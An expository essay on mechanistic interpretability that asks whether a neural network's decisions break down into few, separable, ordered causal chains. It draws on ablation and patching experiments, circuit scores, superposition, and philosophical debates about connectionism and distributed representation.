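# Whether neural network decisions decompose into discrete causal chains

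## What it means for a decision to have a causal chain inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A recurring question in the field is whether a model's answer is caused by a short list of internal events. For example, a language model might complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Perhaps activity in one part of the network encoded the landmark, a later part converted that into a city, a last part raised the score of the word "Rome", and little else mattered. Or perhaps thousands of small effects happened to add up to give "Rome" the highest score.

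Much of the field works from the first picture. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe networks as learned parameters that implement algorithms, with different parts of the network learning different steps. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, notes that the causality literature defines a "mechanism" as a causal chain from cause to effect, and that many interpretability methods in effect search for one. Experiments can test whether such chains exist only once the claim is precise enough to be shown false.

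### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and maintains a vector, a list of numbers, at each token's position. Researchers call this vector the residual stream. As Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, it is the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer "reads from" the stream by taking a linear projection of it as input, and "writes to" the stream by adding its output back.

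Two types of layer alternate. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which move information between positions. Each head assigns weights to the current and earlier tokens, mixes their content in those proportions, and adds the mixture to the stream at the current position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues show that running every head separately and adding up the results is algebraically the same as the single joint operation that textbooks often present. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, which each take a weighted sum of their inputs and pass it through a non-linear function. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into one score, called a logit, for each word of the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

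Here, a "decision" is the logit of the chosen output minus the logit of its rival, with no psychological meaning implied. A standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of naming the person who receives something. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, ran GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, on 100,000 such sentences. The correct name's logit was 3.56 nats higher than the other name's on average, and it was higher in 99.3% of cases. A difference of 2 nats makes one answer about seven times as probable as the other.

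Since the final stream is a sum, so is the margin, apart from one scaling factor:

margin = (w·e + Σ w·aᵢ + Σ w·mₗ) / ρ

Here e is the embedding, aᵢ the output of head i, mₗ the output of MLP layer l, w the direction that separates the two answers' logits, and ρ the overall scale of the final stream. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, checked this identity on Qwen3-4B (about four billion parameters) and found that the computed sum differed from the actual margin by 0.045 nats on average. This additivity is also a good reason to measure decisions by margins. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, note that a component that adds 2 to a logit may raise the answer's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending only on the starting probability.

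Every transformer decision therefore breaks down exactly into contributions, but this falls short of a causal account because the sum attributes each nat to the last component that wrote it. Gao and Gao's prompts list sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" and leave the last label blank. Attention in the final six layers directly contributed 0.66 of a 0.68-nat margin. Attention in layers 21 to 29, which contain the heads that collect the labels, directly contributed only 0.14, while the late MLPs reduced the margin. Yet replacing the outputs of twenty of those collecting heads with outputs from a matched prompt with the opposite answer produced about 60% of the shift towards that answer, which indicates that the late heads were largely passing on what earlier ones had gathered.

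### Features and superposition

Attention heads and neurons are the parts named in a network's engineering diagram, but they may be the wrong parts for describing a causal chain. Interpretability researchers more often want to talk about features, which are directions or units in a network's activations that represent some property of the input or of the coming output, such as "this text is French". Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which the field calls polysemanticity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) notes that it would be convenient if each neuron corresponded to one feature. Sharkey and colleagues report that many attention heads are polysemantic too, and that there is some evidence that single representations extend over several layers.

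The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons. A space of n dimensions can hold only n exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold a great many that are almost perpendicular. The commentary *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* explains that a network can therefore assign features to almost perpendicular directions, though this causes some interference between them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in a network with five features and only two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the trained network represented only the two most important. When the features were rarely active, it represented more than two, despite the interference.

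Whether a decision has a causal chain can depend on how the network is divided into parts. A decision might run through three features in sequence while each feature is spread across hundreds of neurons. Someone who treated neurons as the parts would then find no chain, and removing a single neuron would damage many features slightly. The problem is worse in the residual stream, because rotating it along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so there is no special reason to treat its individual coordinates as the parts. This is why researchers are interested in tools such as sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

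### Removing and replacing parts

In ablation, the basic experiment, researchers remove one component's contribution, run the rest of the network as usual, and measure how the margin changes. The difficulty is choosing what to replace that contribution with. Zero ablation sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy and suggested that later layers may rely on the component's average output as a constant, so setting it to zero is an arbitrary disturbance rather than a neutral removal. Mean ablation substitutes the average output over a reference set of inputs. This removes only what varies across the set, so the choice of set matters. For the IOI task, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, because averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice.

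Resampling ablation replaces a component's value with its value on another real input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) credits Chan and colleagues with the argument for this method, which is that using zeros or means pushes the model too far from any activation that could really occur. Mueller cites an example from Nanda in which two neurons' joint activity always lies on a circle, so their mean is the centre, a state that no input produces.

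The details of a replacement test can change its result. Gao and Gao kept 67 named heads and the late MLPs, and replaced the output of every other head at the final position. When they used averages over ordinary text as the replacement, the margin fell from 1.13 to −0.79. A random set of heads gave −0.83 and keeping no heads gave −0.82, so this test could not have distinguished a good circuit from a bad one, and the drop does not refute their circuit. When they instead resampled values from closely matched prompts and enlarged the set to 79 heads, the circuit kept about 60% of the margin and a random set kept about 14%.

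Activation patching is a more targeted version of the same idea. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the procedure roughly as follows.

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its internal activations.
3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one chosen activation with the saved value.
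4. Measure how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeat for every other activation of interest.

Noising copies a component's activation from a corrupted prompt into a clean one to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising copies in the other direction to test whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Both methods detect only components that handle the difference between the two prompts. Patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find parts that distinguish the two politicians, but will miss any part that establishes that the answer should be a country. A refinement called path patching lets the copied value reach only one chosen later component, which tests whether the first component affects the output through the second.

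### Circuits and their scores

A model's computation forms a graph, with components as nodes and the connections between them as edges. A circuit is a subgraph said to carry out a particular behaviour. To test a circuit C, researchers run the model M with everything outside C ablated and record the margin m(C). They also record m(∅), the margin with everything ablated, and m(M∖C), the margin with only the circuit ablated. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives the two standard scores, averaged over inputs, in this form:

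faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour remains when the circuit is removed, so lower is better. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) presents a circuit of only 11 neurons with a faithfulness of 0.95 and a completeness of 0.2, measured on the probability of one predicted word.

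Wang and colleagues used a more demanding notion of completeness. For every subset K of the circuit, the circuit and the model should perform about equally well after K is removed from both. The number of subsets doubles with each added node, so checking them all is impractical for large circuits, and the team sampled subsets instead.

None of these scores specifies how small a circuit must be. Smaller circuits tend to be less faithful, as *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) observes, so every reported circuit is a compromise between size and faithfulness. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by 1% of the components recovering 80% of the performance than by 10% recovering 90%. That seems a sensible way to rank circuits, but it gives no threshold for how many components are too many.

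### Four requirements

A decision has a causal chain inside a network if the parts behind it are separable, few, ordered in steps, and identifiable as the ones responsible. People on both sides tend to argue about all four properties at once, even though any of them can fail while others hold.

Parts of a network are separable if the effect of each can be described without describing the state of all the others, so that removing part A has about the same effect whether or not part B is present. If the effects instead come from interactions between parts, there is no definite answer to how much one part contributed, just as no definite share of a rectangle's area is due to its width.

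The contributions to a decision are few if a small share of the network accounts for most of the margin. Someone can deny that they are few and still accept that each one is well defined. On that view, a full list of contributions would cover nearly the whole network. The view that decisions do not decompose into discrete causal chains is usually called distributed computation. The term covers both the claim that a decision comes from very many small contributions and the claim that it comes from interacting ones, with none decisive alone in either case. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the second.

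In a causal chain, each part must have its effect because of what an earlier part supplied. For example, a head in layer 8 must affect the output because of what a head in layer 5 supplied. Running in sequence is not enough, since a network's layers do that whatever they compute. The alternative to a chain is that the parts act side by side, each nudging the output independently. Testing the links one by one is not enough to establish a chain either. Mueller uses a philosophers' example in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks, and the hiker lives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have lived without it. Pairwise links add up to a chain if everything passes through a bottleneck. Mueller sees no reason to expect bottlenecks at the level of neurons, heads or extracted features;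 the full residual vector is one, but it is too coarse to interpret.

Finally, the parts are identifiable if the evidence singles them out from rival candidates. To deny this is to claim that several different circuits, perhaps with different explanations, pass the same tests equally well. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) acknowledges that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, but suggests that one which is both faithful and complete "should be relatively unique". Researchers have since tested this expectation. A related difficulty arises when matching a circuit to a simpler, higher-level algorithm. The formal relation for this is causal abstraction, which requires the circuit and the algorithm to respond to interventions in the same way.

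### A margin of 3.0, produced in different ways

Suppose a model chooses "Mary" over "John" by a margin of 3.0, and ablating all its components reduces the margin to 0. The margin could come from three components that contribute 1.0 each or from 300 that contribute 0.01 each, and the model's output would be the same.

Removing the three largest contributors lowers the margin to 0 in the first network and to 2.97 in the second. An experimenter who ignores effects smaller than 0.05 will report that no component of the second network matters. Both networks fully satisfy separability and differ only in whether the parts are few. Neither has any order, since all the contributions go straight to the output.

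Scoring the answer only as right or wrong would be misleading even in this easy case. If we add one opposing component worth −2.995 to the second network, the margin becomes 0.005. Removing any one of the 300 small contributors then flips the answer, so each of them looks decisive. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a threshold measure can make one contributor among many appear to be all that matters because it happens to move the total across the threshold.

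Real networks can fall between the two versions. In Gao and Gao's study, no head wrote more than 0.2 nats of the answer directly, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven heads. Removing any single label-collecting head caused a drop of at most 0.09 nats. Removing twenty together caused a drop of 0.74 nats, while removing twenty random heads from the same layers made almost no difference. Forty-six heads, about 4% of the 1,152 in Qwen3-4B, accounted for 80% of the direct change when Gao and Gao switched the correct answer. That is a small fraction of the model's heads, but still a lot to explain individually.

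Redundancy can also mislead an experimenter who removes components one at a time. Suppose the margin of 3.0 comes from two components, A and B, either of which can produce all of it. Removing just one leaves the margin at 3.0, so the experimenter will conclude that neither matters, although removing both reduces the margin to zero. Mueller compares this to two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Taking away one rock would not have saved the bottle, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke it. If A and B are both needed, testing them one at a time overstates their combined effect. Removing either one eliminates the full 3.0, so the two effects add up to 6.0, twice the actual margin.

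| Source of the 3.0 margin | Sum of single-removal effects | Circuit tested | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three parts of 1.0 | 3.0 | all three | 1 | 0 |
| 300 parts of 0.01 | 3.0 | any three | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Two parts, either suffices | 0 | one of them | 1 | 1 |
| Two parts, either suffices | 0 | both | 1 | 0 |
| Two parts, both needed | 6.0 | one of them | 0 | 0 |
| Two parts, both needed | 6.0 | both | 1 | 0 |

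A circuit that includes only one of the two redundant parts is perfectly faithful, whichever part it includes. We therefore cannot use faithfulness alone to choose between the two possible circuits, or even to detect that there are two. The omission does show up in the completeness score, which is 1, the worst possible.

Patching in both directions also helps. If either A or B is sufficient for the answer, noising one alone changes nothing, but denoising one restores the answer. If both are needed, noising either one destroys the answer, and denoising only one does not restore it. Noising and denoising single parts can therefore reveal structure that one method alone would miss, at least for pairs. With larger groups, the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable, and Mueller recommends greedy searches over sets of components as a compromise.

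How often this happens in trained language models is less clear than the examples suggest. Mueller concedes that when several components promote the same output, their effects usually add, so each has a measurable effect. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed case in a large language model of components that were fully redundant while all active at once. There is better evidence for self-repair, in which later parts of the network compensate for a component that an experimenter has removed. This compensation tends to be partial. Heimersheim and Nanda cite about 70%, which would make a component with an effect of 1.0 appear to have an effect of 0.3.

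## Arguments that a network's decisions have no separable causes

Some researchers doubt, before looking at any experiment, that a large network's decisions could have a few separable causes. They cite the size of networks, how densely their parts interact and how they store what they have learned. Others have equally general reasons for optimism. Much of this debate is about whether people can understand an entire model, and an argument can succeed on that question but still leave open whether a single decision has a causal chain.

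### Complexity and compression

AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a commentary by Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, compares neural networks with other complex systems. By this they mean systems with an enormous number of components, weak and nonlinear connections between them, and emergent properties that smaller collections of those components lack. Scientists rarely explain such systems from the bottom up. Meteorologists do not track individual air molecules, and few psychologists try to explain behaviour by adding up each neuron's contribution. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that interpretability research should also start from large-scale properties. They add that the field has a poor record, citing examples including a months-long study of the Chinchilla language model that only partly explained how it performed the task being studied, and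 disappointing results with sparse autoencoders.

The phrase "weak, nonlinear connections" combines the two claims that are called distributed computation. "Weak" suggests that the causes are too many to list, and "nonlinear" suggests that they are not separable. We cannot tell which of these claims is true of a network, or to what degree, just from knowing that it is a complex system.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that the weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind has to fit into about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. If anyone could compress a model's behaviour that far, they argue, the model itself could probably be orders of magnitude smaller. They quote the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether an image contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

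This argument is persuasive about whole models, but it does not carry over to single decisions. No paragraph can summarise a telephone directory, since the numbers follow no pattern, yet any one lookup depends on a single line. Similarly, a terabyte model could hold a billion unrelated entries of a kilobyte each, which would make it impossible to compress, and still produce every answer from one entry. A function with a short description can also produce outputs that have no short list of causes. A programmer can write a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles a file into a short code, in a page or two, but every bit of the output depends on every bit of the file through many rounds of mixing. Hinton's remark is likewise about a rule for all images, so it leaves open whether a network recognised the pedestrian in one particular image because of a few features, such as a pair of legs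 below a coat.

Someone could still object that an explanation of a single decision is short only because it relies on a large vocabulary of features. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei reports that Anthropic, the AI company he leads, found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, and he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Picking one item out of a billion takes about 30 bits, so a chain of ten features takes about 300 bits, or less than 40 bytes, to write down. But each feature named in the chain stands for a direction in the network's activations, given by perhaps thousands of numbers, and somebody has to work out what it represents. The full dictionary of features could be larger than the model. This makes explanations harder to produce, but it doesn't affect how many features took part in the decision.

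Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue that compression discards edge cases, unusual inputs for which no simple rule gives the right answer, and that risks often arise in these cases. This seems a better argument against short causal chains than the one about file size. Suppose ten components account for all but about 0.2 nats of the margin on a typical input. If the margin is 3 nats, they explain the decision very well. On another input, the ten might nearly cancel and leave a margin of 0.1 nats. The answer would then depend on the remaining 0.2 nats, which could come from hundreds of components. So a network could have short causal chains behind its easy decisions but not its close ones.

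However, a network could handle an unusual input confidently, through a mechanism dedicated to such exceptions. The explanation would then be short but different from the usual one, and a researcher who studied only typical inputs would miss it.

### Weather, and people's reasons for acting

The comparison with weather helps the sceptics less than it first appears to. Forecasters can replace molecules with an average temperature and pressure because molecules of the same kind are interchangeable. Two weights in a trained network are usually not, so averaging them would discard what the network had learned. Meteorologists also divide the atmosphere into large, identifiable parts, as when they say that a cold front, which consists of a vast number of molecules, caused a storm. If networks resemble the weather, single neurons may be the wrong parts to study, as researchers who look for features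 already believe.

An experimenter can also rerun a network with any component changed, whereas nobody can rerun yesterday's weather with one front removed. The weather analogy would be persuasive again if measurements showed that small differences inside a network grow quickly enough to make every large-scale summary of what it is doing unreliable, as they do in long-range forecasts.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that people cannot explain many of their own decisions. A driver who chooses one of two adjacent parking spaces often cannot say why. They connect this with Polanyi's paradox, the observation that "we know more than we can tell", and suggest that a step-by-step account of an AI's reasoning may be just as unattainable.

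However, what people can report is weak evidence about what caused their behaviour. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the signal crosses a single synapse from a sensory neuron to a motor neuron, and the leg kicks. This is among the shortest causal chains in the nervous system, yet the patient cannot introspect any of it. Interpretability researchers read and change a model's activations, so they do not depend on the model's account of itself.

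Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that it is only an assumption that AI reasoning consists of "specific, human-graspable processes". But a process can be specific without being graspable. The discussion under *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions as logically independent of the hypothesis that people can understand those features. A network might work mostly by manipulating a few features that mean nothing to us. Its decisions would then have causal chains that we would have trouble describing.

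### Populations instead of circuits

Hendrycks and Hiscott instead recommend representation engineering, which studies patterns of activity across many neurons. The method comes from a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues.

1. Run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one property, such as instructions to answer honestly and dishonestly.
2. Record the activations at some layer, and find the direction v that best separates the two sets.
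3. Measure how far the activation on a new prompt lies along v, which gives an estimate of how strongly the property is present.
4. Add a multiple of v to the activation h, so that it becomes h + αv, and check whether the behaviour changes.

Hendrycks and Hiscott say they have used such methods to make models more honest, to make them more robust to adversarial attacks and to remove dangerous knowledge. They also point out that models often keep most of their behaviour when someone removes entire layers, and infer that the organisation between components matters more than the components do. This evidence is ambiguous. Removing a layer deletes only what that layer added to the residual stream and leaves what earlier layers wrote. If the behaviour persists, the layer may have contributed little to it, or other layers may have compensated. In either case, a short causal chain could still run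 through the remaining layers.

By the definition used here, the direction v is a feature, so representation engineers and circuit researchers are often talking about the same kind of object. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, note that Zou and colleagues present their method as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, but they count it as part of the field on a broader definition. The two groups differ mainly over whether to trace how one feature produces the next. Representation engineering can succeed without doing so. If adding v makes a model more honest, we learn that v can influence honesty, but not what normally sets the activation along v or how much v contributed to an answer without intervention. Anthropic's "Golden Gate Claude" demonstration has the same limitation. Amodei describes how amplifying a feature for the Golden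 Gate Bridge made the model bring up the bridge in unrelated conversations, but this reveals little about how the model normally handles those conversations.

Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement about brains. In *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021), David Barack and John Krakauer contrast a Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, with a Hopfieldian one, named after the physicist John Hopfield. On the Sherringtonian view, specific neurons and their connections explain cognition, with each node operating on the signals it receives and passing on the result. On the Hopfieldian view, the state of a whole population is a point in a space with many dimensions, and cognition consists of movement within such spaces or transformations between them, which makes the identity of particular neurons secondary. Barack and Krakauer argue that only the Hopfieldian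 view can explain cognition.

Even if they are right, decisions could have causal chains. A population might pass through a series of distinct states, each causing the next. Whether the population also has separable parts depends on how its dimensions interact. In the Colosseum example, some dimensions might encode the landmark and others the fact that the question is about a city. If an experimenter can change one group without disturbing what the other does, the population has parts, even though no neuron corresponds to them. If the dimensions only have an effect in combination, the only cause at each step is the state of the entire population. Much current interpretability research draws on both views, defining features over populations and then trying to connect them into circuits.

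### Beliefs that share the same weights

The most detailed argument against discrete causes comes from philosophy and predates modern deep learning. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, examined connectionism, which models cognition with networks of simple units and weighted connections. They asked what would happen to folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people's actions by their beliefs and desires, if human memory worked like some of these networks.

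Ramsey and colleagues argue that folk psychology is committed to what they call propositional modularity, the claim that beliefs are functionally discrete states that have meanings and cause other beliefs and eventually behaviour. "Functionally discrete" means that a person can gain or lose beliefs one at a time. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. It also means that one belief can contribute to a person's reasoning while another does not. Suppose a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief is enough for him to conclude that the butler is lying. When he draws that conclusion, we assume there is a fact about whether he used the hotel belief, the train belief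 or both.

If the parts are stored beliefs, this comes close to requiring that the causes of a decision be separable and identifiable. Ramsey and colleagues then built a network that, in their view, has no such parts. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit, with 73 adjustable weights and biases in total. They trained it to classify 16 propositions as true or false, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Fish have legs" (false). Each input was a string of 16 bits, eight for the animal and eight for the property. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. It also generalised, classifying "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false, although neither had appeared in training.

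Every answer Network A gives draws on many of its weights, and every weight helps to encode many propositions. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it "makes no sense" to ask whether the representation of one particular proposition played a causal role in an output. They also trained Network B on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". In a traditional model of memory, such as a diagram of labelled nodes and links, the added proposition would be easy to locate. Networks A and B differed in many places, and the differences did not correspond to the new proposition in any systematic way. Both networks had stored that dogs have fur, but they shared no feature of their units and weights that marked them as having stored it.

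The argument by Ramsey and colleagues is limited evidence about modern networks. They claim only that beliefs as folk psychology conceives them do not exist if human memory works like a network that spreads information widely and whose hidden units have no comfortable symbolic interpretation. Interpretability researchers want to know whether a language model is such a network, and the argument cannot settle that because it assumes a network of this kind.

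They also relied on inspecting the weights of Network A and did not test whether one proposition could be removed while leaving the rest intact. The comparison with Network B is a poor substitute for this test, because two separately trained networks may differ for reasons unrelated to the extra proposition, such as different starting weights. A more informative test would be to add "Fish have eggs" to a copy of Network A with the smallest possible adjustment to its weights and see which other answers changed.

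Ramsey and colleagues anticipate the objection that their networks contain a discrete code nobody has noticed. For comparison, a word processor may scatter the pieces of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can erase that sentence alone. They concede that something similar might be true of Network A and that discovering it would seriously undermine their argument, but they place the burden of proof on the critic. People who train sparse autoencoders have in effect taken on the task of showing that such a code exists.

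A network can store items so that one can be deleted without affecting the others, even when all the items share all the weights. Suppose a network's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and it should answer 4 to the input (1, 1) and 2 to the input (1, −1). Weights of (3, 1) achieve this, since 3 + 1 = 4 and 3 − 1 = 2, and each answer depends on both weights. If we change the weights to (2, 2), the network still answers 4 to the first input but answers 0 to the second. We have deleted the second item and kept the first, but we had to change both weights to do so.

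This works because the two inputs are perpendicular, so information stored along one direction has no effect along the other. The inputs to Network A overlap much more. The codes for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" share six of their eight active bits. Such overlap lets a network generalize from one case to similar ones, but it also makes a clean deletion harder. The hidden units might separate the propositions again, but looking at the weights is not enough to tell whether they do.

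Ramsey and colleagues also consider the objection that a belief could be the pattern of activity in a network's hidden units, such as the pattern across Network A's four hidden units when it receives "Dogs have fur". They answer that people hold many beliefs for years, whereas the pattern exists only while the network is processing that input. This is a fair point about beliefs, but a causal chain behind one decision only has to exist while the decision is being made, so the objection is more promising here. However, the pattern is the state of the entire hidden layer. Everything passes through that layer, so calling its state the cause of the answer does not divide the computation into parts.

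### Replies to the argument from shared storage

The philosopher Andy Clark accepted that connectionist networks superimpose their memories on the same weights. He regards this "superpositional storage" as one of the main attractions of such models, as Stich reports in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*. But Clark thought we could still say which belief caused an action. Stich explains in *Do True Believers Exist?* that, for Clark, a belief caused an action if the agent would not have performed the action without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without believing there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur.

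Stich objects that Clark's test fails when more than one belief is sufficient for the conclusion. Suppose Clouseau relied on the train belief. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so the test would not count the train belief as a cause. Redundant components create the same problem for single ablations, and experimenters can get around it, for example by removing both candidates together or checking which was active on the occasion. A more basic difficulty is that the test restores discrete causes only where one belief can be removed while the others stay as they were. If Ramsey and colleagues are right about shared storage, this may be impossible inside the network.

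Clark's *Dealing in Futures* offers a different defence of belief descriptions, one that doesn't require beliefs to be discrete causes. On this account, to say that someone believes something is to comment on a wide range of their skills and likely responses. Those skills may depend on many subsystems that each handle an unfamiliar fragment of the task, so nothing localised has to correspond to the belief. Studies of brain damage suggest that abilities such as recognising faces do break up in unexpected ways. By the same reasoning, "the model knows that the Colosseum is in Rome" could be true and useful even if no part of the model corresponds to that knowledge.

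The position of Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist whose account of connectionism Ramsey and colleagues draw on, is harder to classify. He held that at a lower level of description, a network satisfies many soft numerical constraints in parallel. At a higher level, it can appear to apply rules one after another, but it will sometimes depart from them because it isn't actually using any rules. He compared the relation between traditional and connectionist models to that between classical and quantum mechanics, in which the older theory is a good approximation within limits. Ramsey and colleagues prefer a comparison with caloric, the heat fluid that physicists once believed in and then abandoned altogether.

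Smolensky also gave an example of how parts can change with their surroundings. Subtracting a network's representation of a cup without coffee from its representation of a cup with coffee leaves a representation of coffee that includes details such as contact with porcelain. Starting with a can of coffee would leave a different representation. A researcher looking for a single coffee feature would then find a family of related patterns and have to decide whether they count as one part.

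On Smolensky's account, rules are useful descriptions but less clearly causes. Causal abstraction tests whether they are causes by comparing how the rule and the network respond to interventions. If they respond alike over a wide range of inputs, the rule's steps correspond to real causes. If the rule predicts ordinary outputs well but fails under intervention, it only summarises behaviour.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, criticises the logic of the original argument. Ramsey and colleagues infer that the representation of a given proposition has no causal role because no distinct substructure represents that proposition. Egan replies that this follows only if a state must be physically discrete to be a cause, and they never argue for that. A discrete cause in one science can correspond to a messy collection of things in a more basic one. Her example is the gene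 for sickle-cell anaemia, which she says has no biochemical characterisation. This is an odd choice, since biologists in the 1950s traced the disease to the replacement of a single amino acid in haemoglobin, but her logical point still holds. It shows that a distributed state can be a cause, but leaves open whether any particular one can act independently of the other states that use the same units.

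Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, go further by offering a network as a counterexample. They take Ramsey and colleagues to assume that when the nodes and connections behind one representation are active, every other representation that uses them is active too. Egan reports that in Forster and Saidel's network, a single distributed representation can be added or deleted. Of all the replies, only this one would fully restore discrete causes.

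One could object that nothing in such a model is both truly discrete and truly distributed. The two-weight example suggests an answer. Its weights are shared, but the directions along which it stores information are not, so whether its memory is discrete depends on whether we treat the weights or the directions as the parts. Even if the counterexample succeeds, it shows only that discrete causes and shared storage are compatible, not how often they occur together in networks that nobody designed for the purpose.

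### Reasons to expect separable parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and cognitive scientist Herbert Simon argued that complex systems in general tend to have parts. He called a system nearly decomposable if interactions within its subsystems are strong and interactions between them are weak but not negligible. One example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into poorly insulated cubicles. Temperatures even out quickly among the cubicles in a room but slowly between rooms. Each subsystem behaves almost independently over short periods, and over long periods it responds only to the overall state of the others.

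This gives us a middle position between complete separability and a tangle. For two parts of a network, A and B, we can measure how far they are from acting independently by comparing four versions of the margin:

interaction = m(A and B) − m(A only) − m(B only) + m(neither)

| Relation between A and B | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
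| Nearly decomposable | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Either suffices | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | −3.0 |
| Both needed | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |

When the interaction is 0.1 in a margin of 3.0, describing A and B one at a time loses little. The word "weak" in Hendrycks and Hiscott's definition of a complex system could even favour decomposition, if the weak connections are between groups of components. But many weak interactions can add up. A model with 1,152 attention heads has 662,976 pairs of heads and far more combinations of three or more.

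Simon used a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to explain why such systems should be common. Their watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus assembles a watch in one go, and it falls apart whenever he has to put it down. Hora builds stable units of ten parts and then combines them. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time they add a part, Tempus completes about 43 watches per million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000043), while Hora completes each unit about nine times in ten. Simon concluded that evolution would favour organisms with stable subassemblies.

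This reasoning probably does not apply to neural networks. The usual training method, gradient descent, adjusts all the weights together in small steps, and interrupting it does not destroy the progress already made. Training therefore does not favor finishing one part before starting another. If trained networks are nearly decomposable, their design or the data is a more likely cause. This is plausible for image networks. Kästner and Crook note that natural images are themselves hierarchical, with edges making up shapes and shapes making up objects, and that engineers designed convolutional networks, a standard architecture for images, to match this hierarchy.

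Kästner and Crook agree with Hendrycks and Hiscott that we should study sufficiently complex AI systems as we study organisms, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They point out that biologists explain organisms by finding mechanisms, and they recommend the same strategies for networks. Decomposition breaks a behaviour into sub-functions, and localisation assigns each sub-function to a part of the system. Researchers can then check the result by recomposition, which means rebuilding the system from the proposed parts.

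Their case study is Chris Olah and colleagues' work on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team generated images that strongly activated individual neurons, and grouped the neurons of the first five convolutional layers into families by what they responded to. They then traced the connections backwards from neurons that seemed to detect curves. Early neurons detect small striped patterns, later ones combine these into lines and rough curves, and the final ones combine those into curves. The team used artificial images to test whether the final neurons were responding to particular curved objects instead, and found that they kept responding to curves regardless of colour or fill. Finally, they set the weights of a new network by hand to follow the proposed algorithm, and it responded to the same images in a very similar way.

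The curve-detection circuit contains around 50,000 parameters, and its discoverers say that a few English sentences can describe the algorithm. This is direct evidence that large numbers of trained weights can have short descriptions. But the case is a favourable one, because curve detection takes place early in the network and the circuit contains many near-copies of the same detector at different angles, which makes it easy to summarise. Explaining how the network detects curves also falls far short of explaining why it classified a photograph as a dog.

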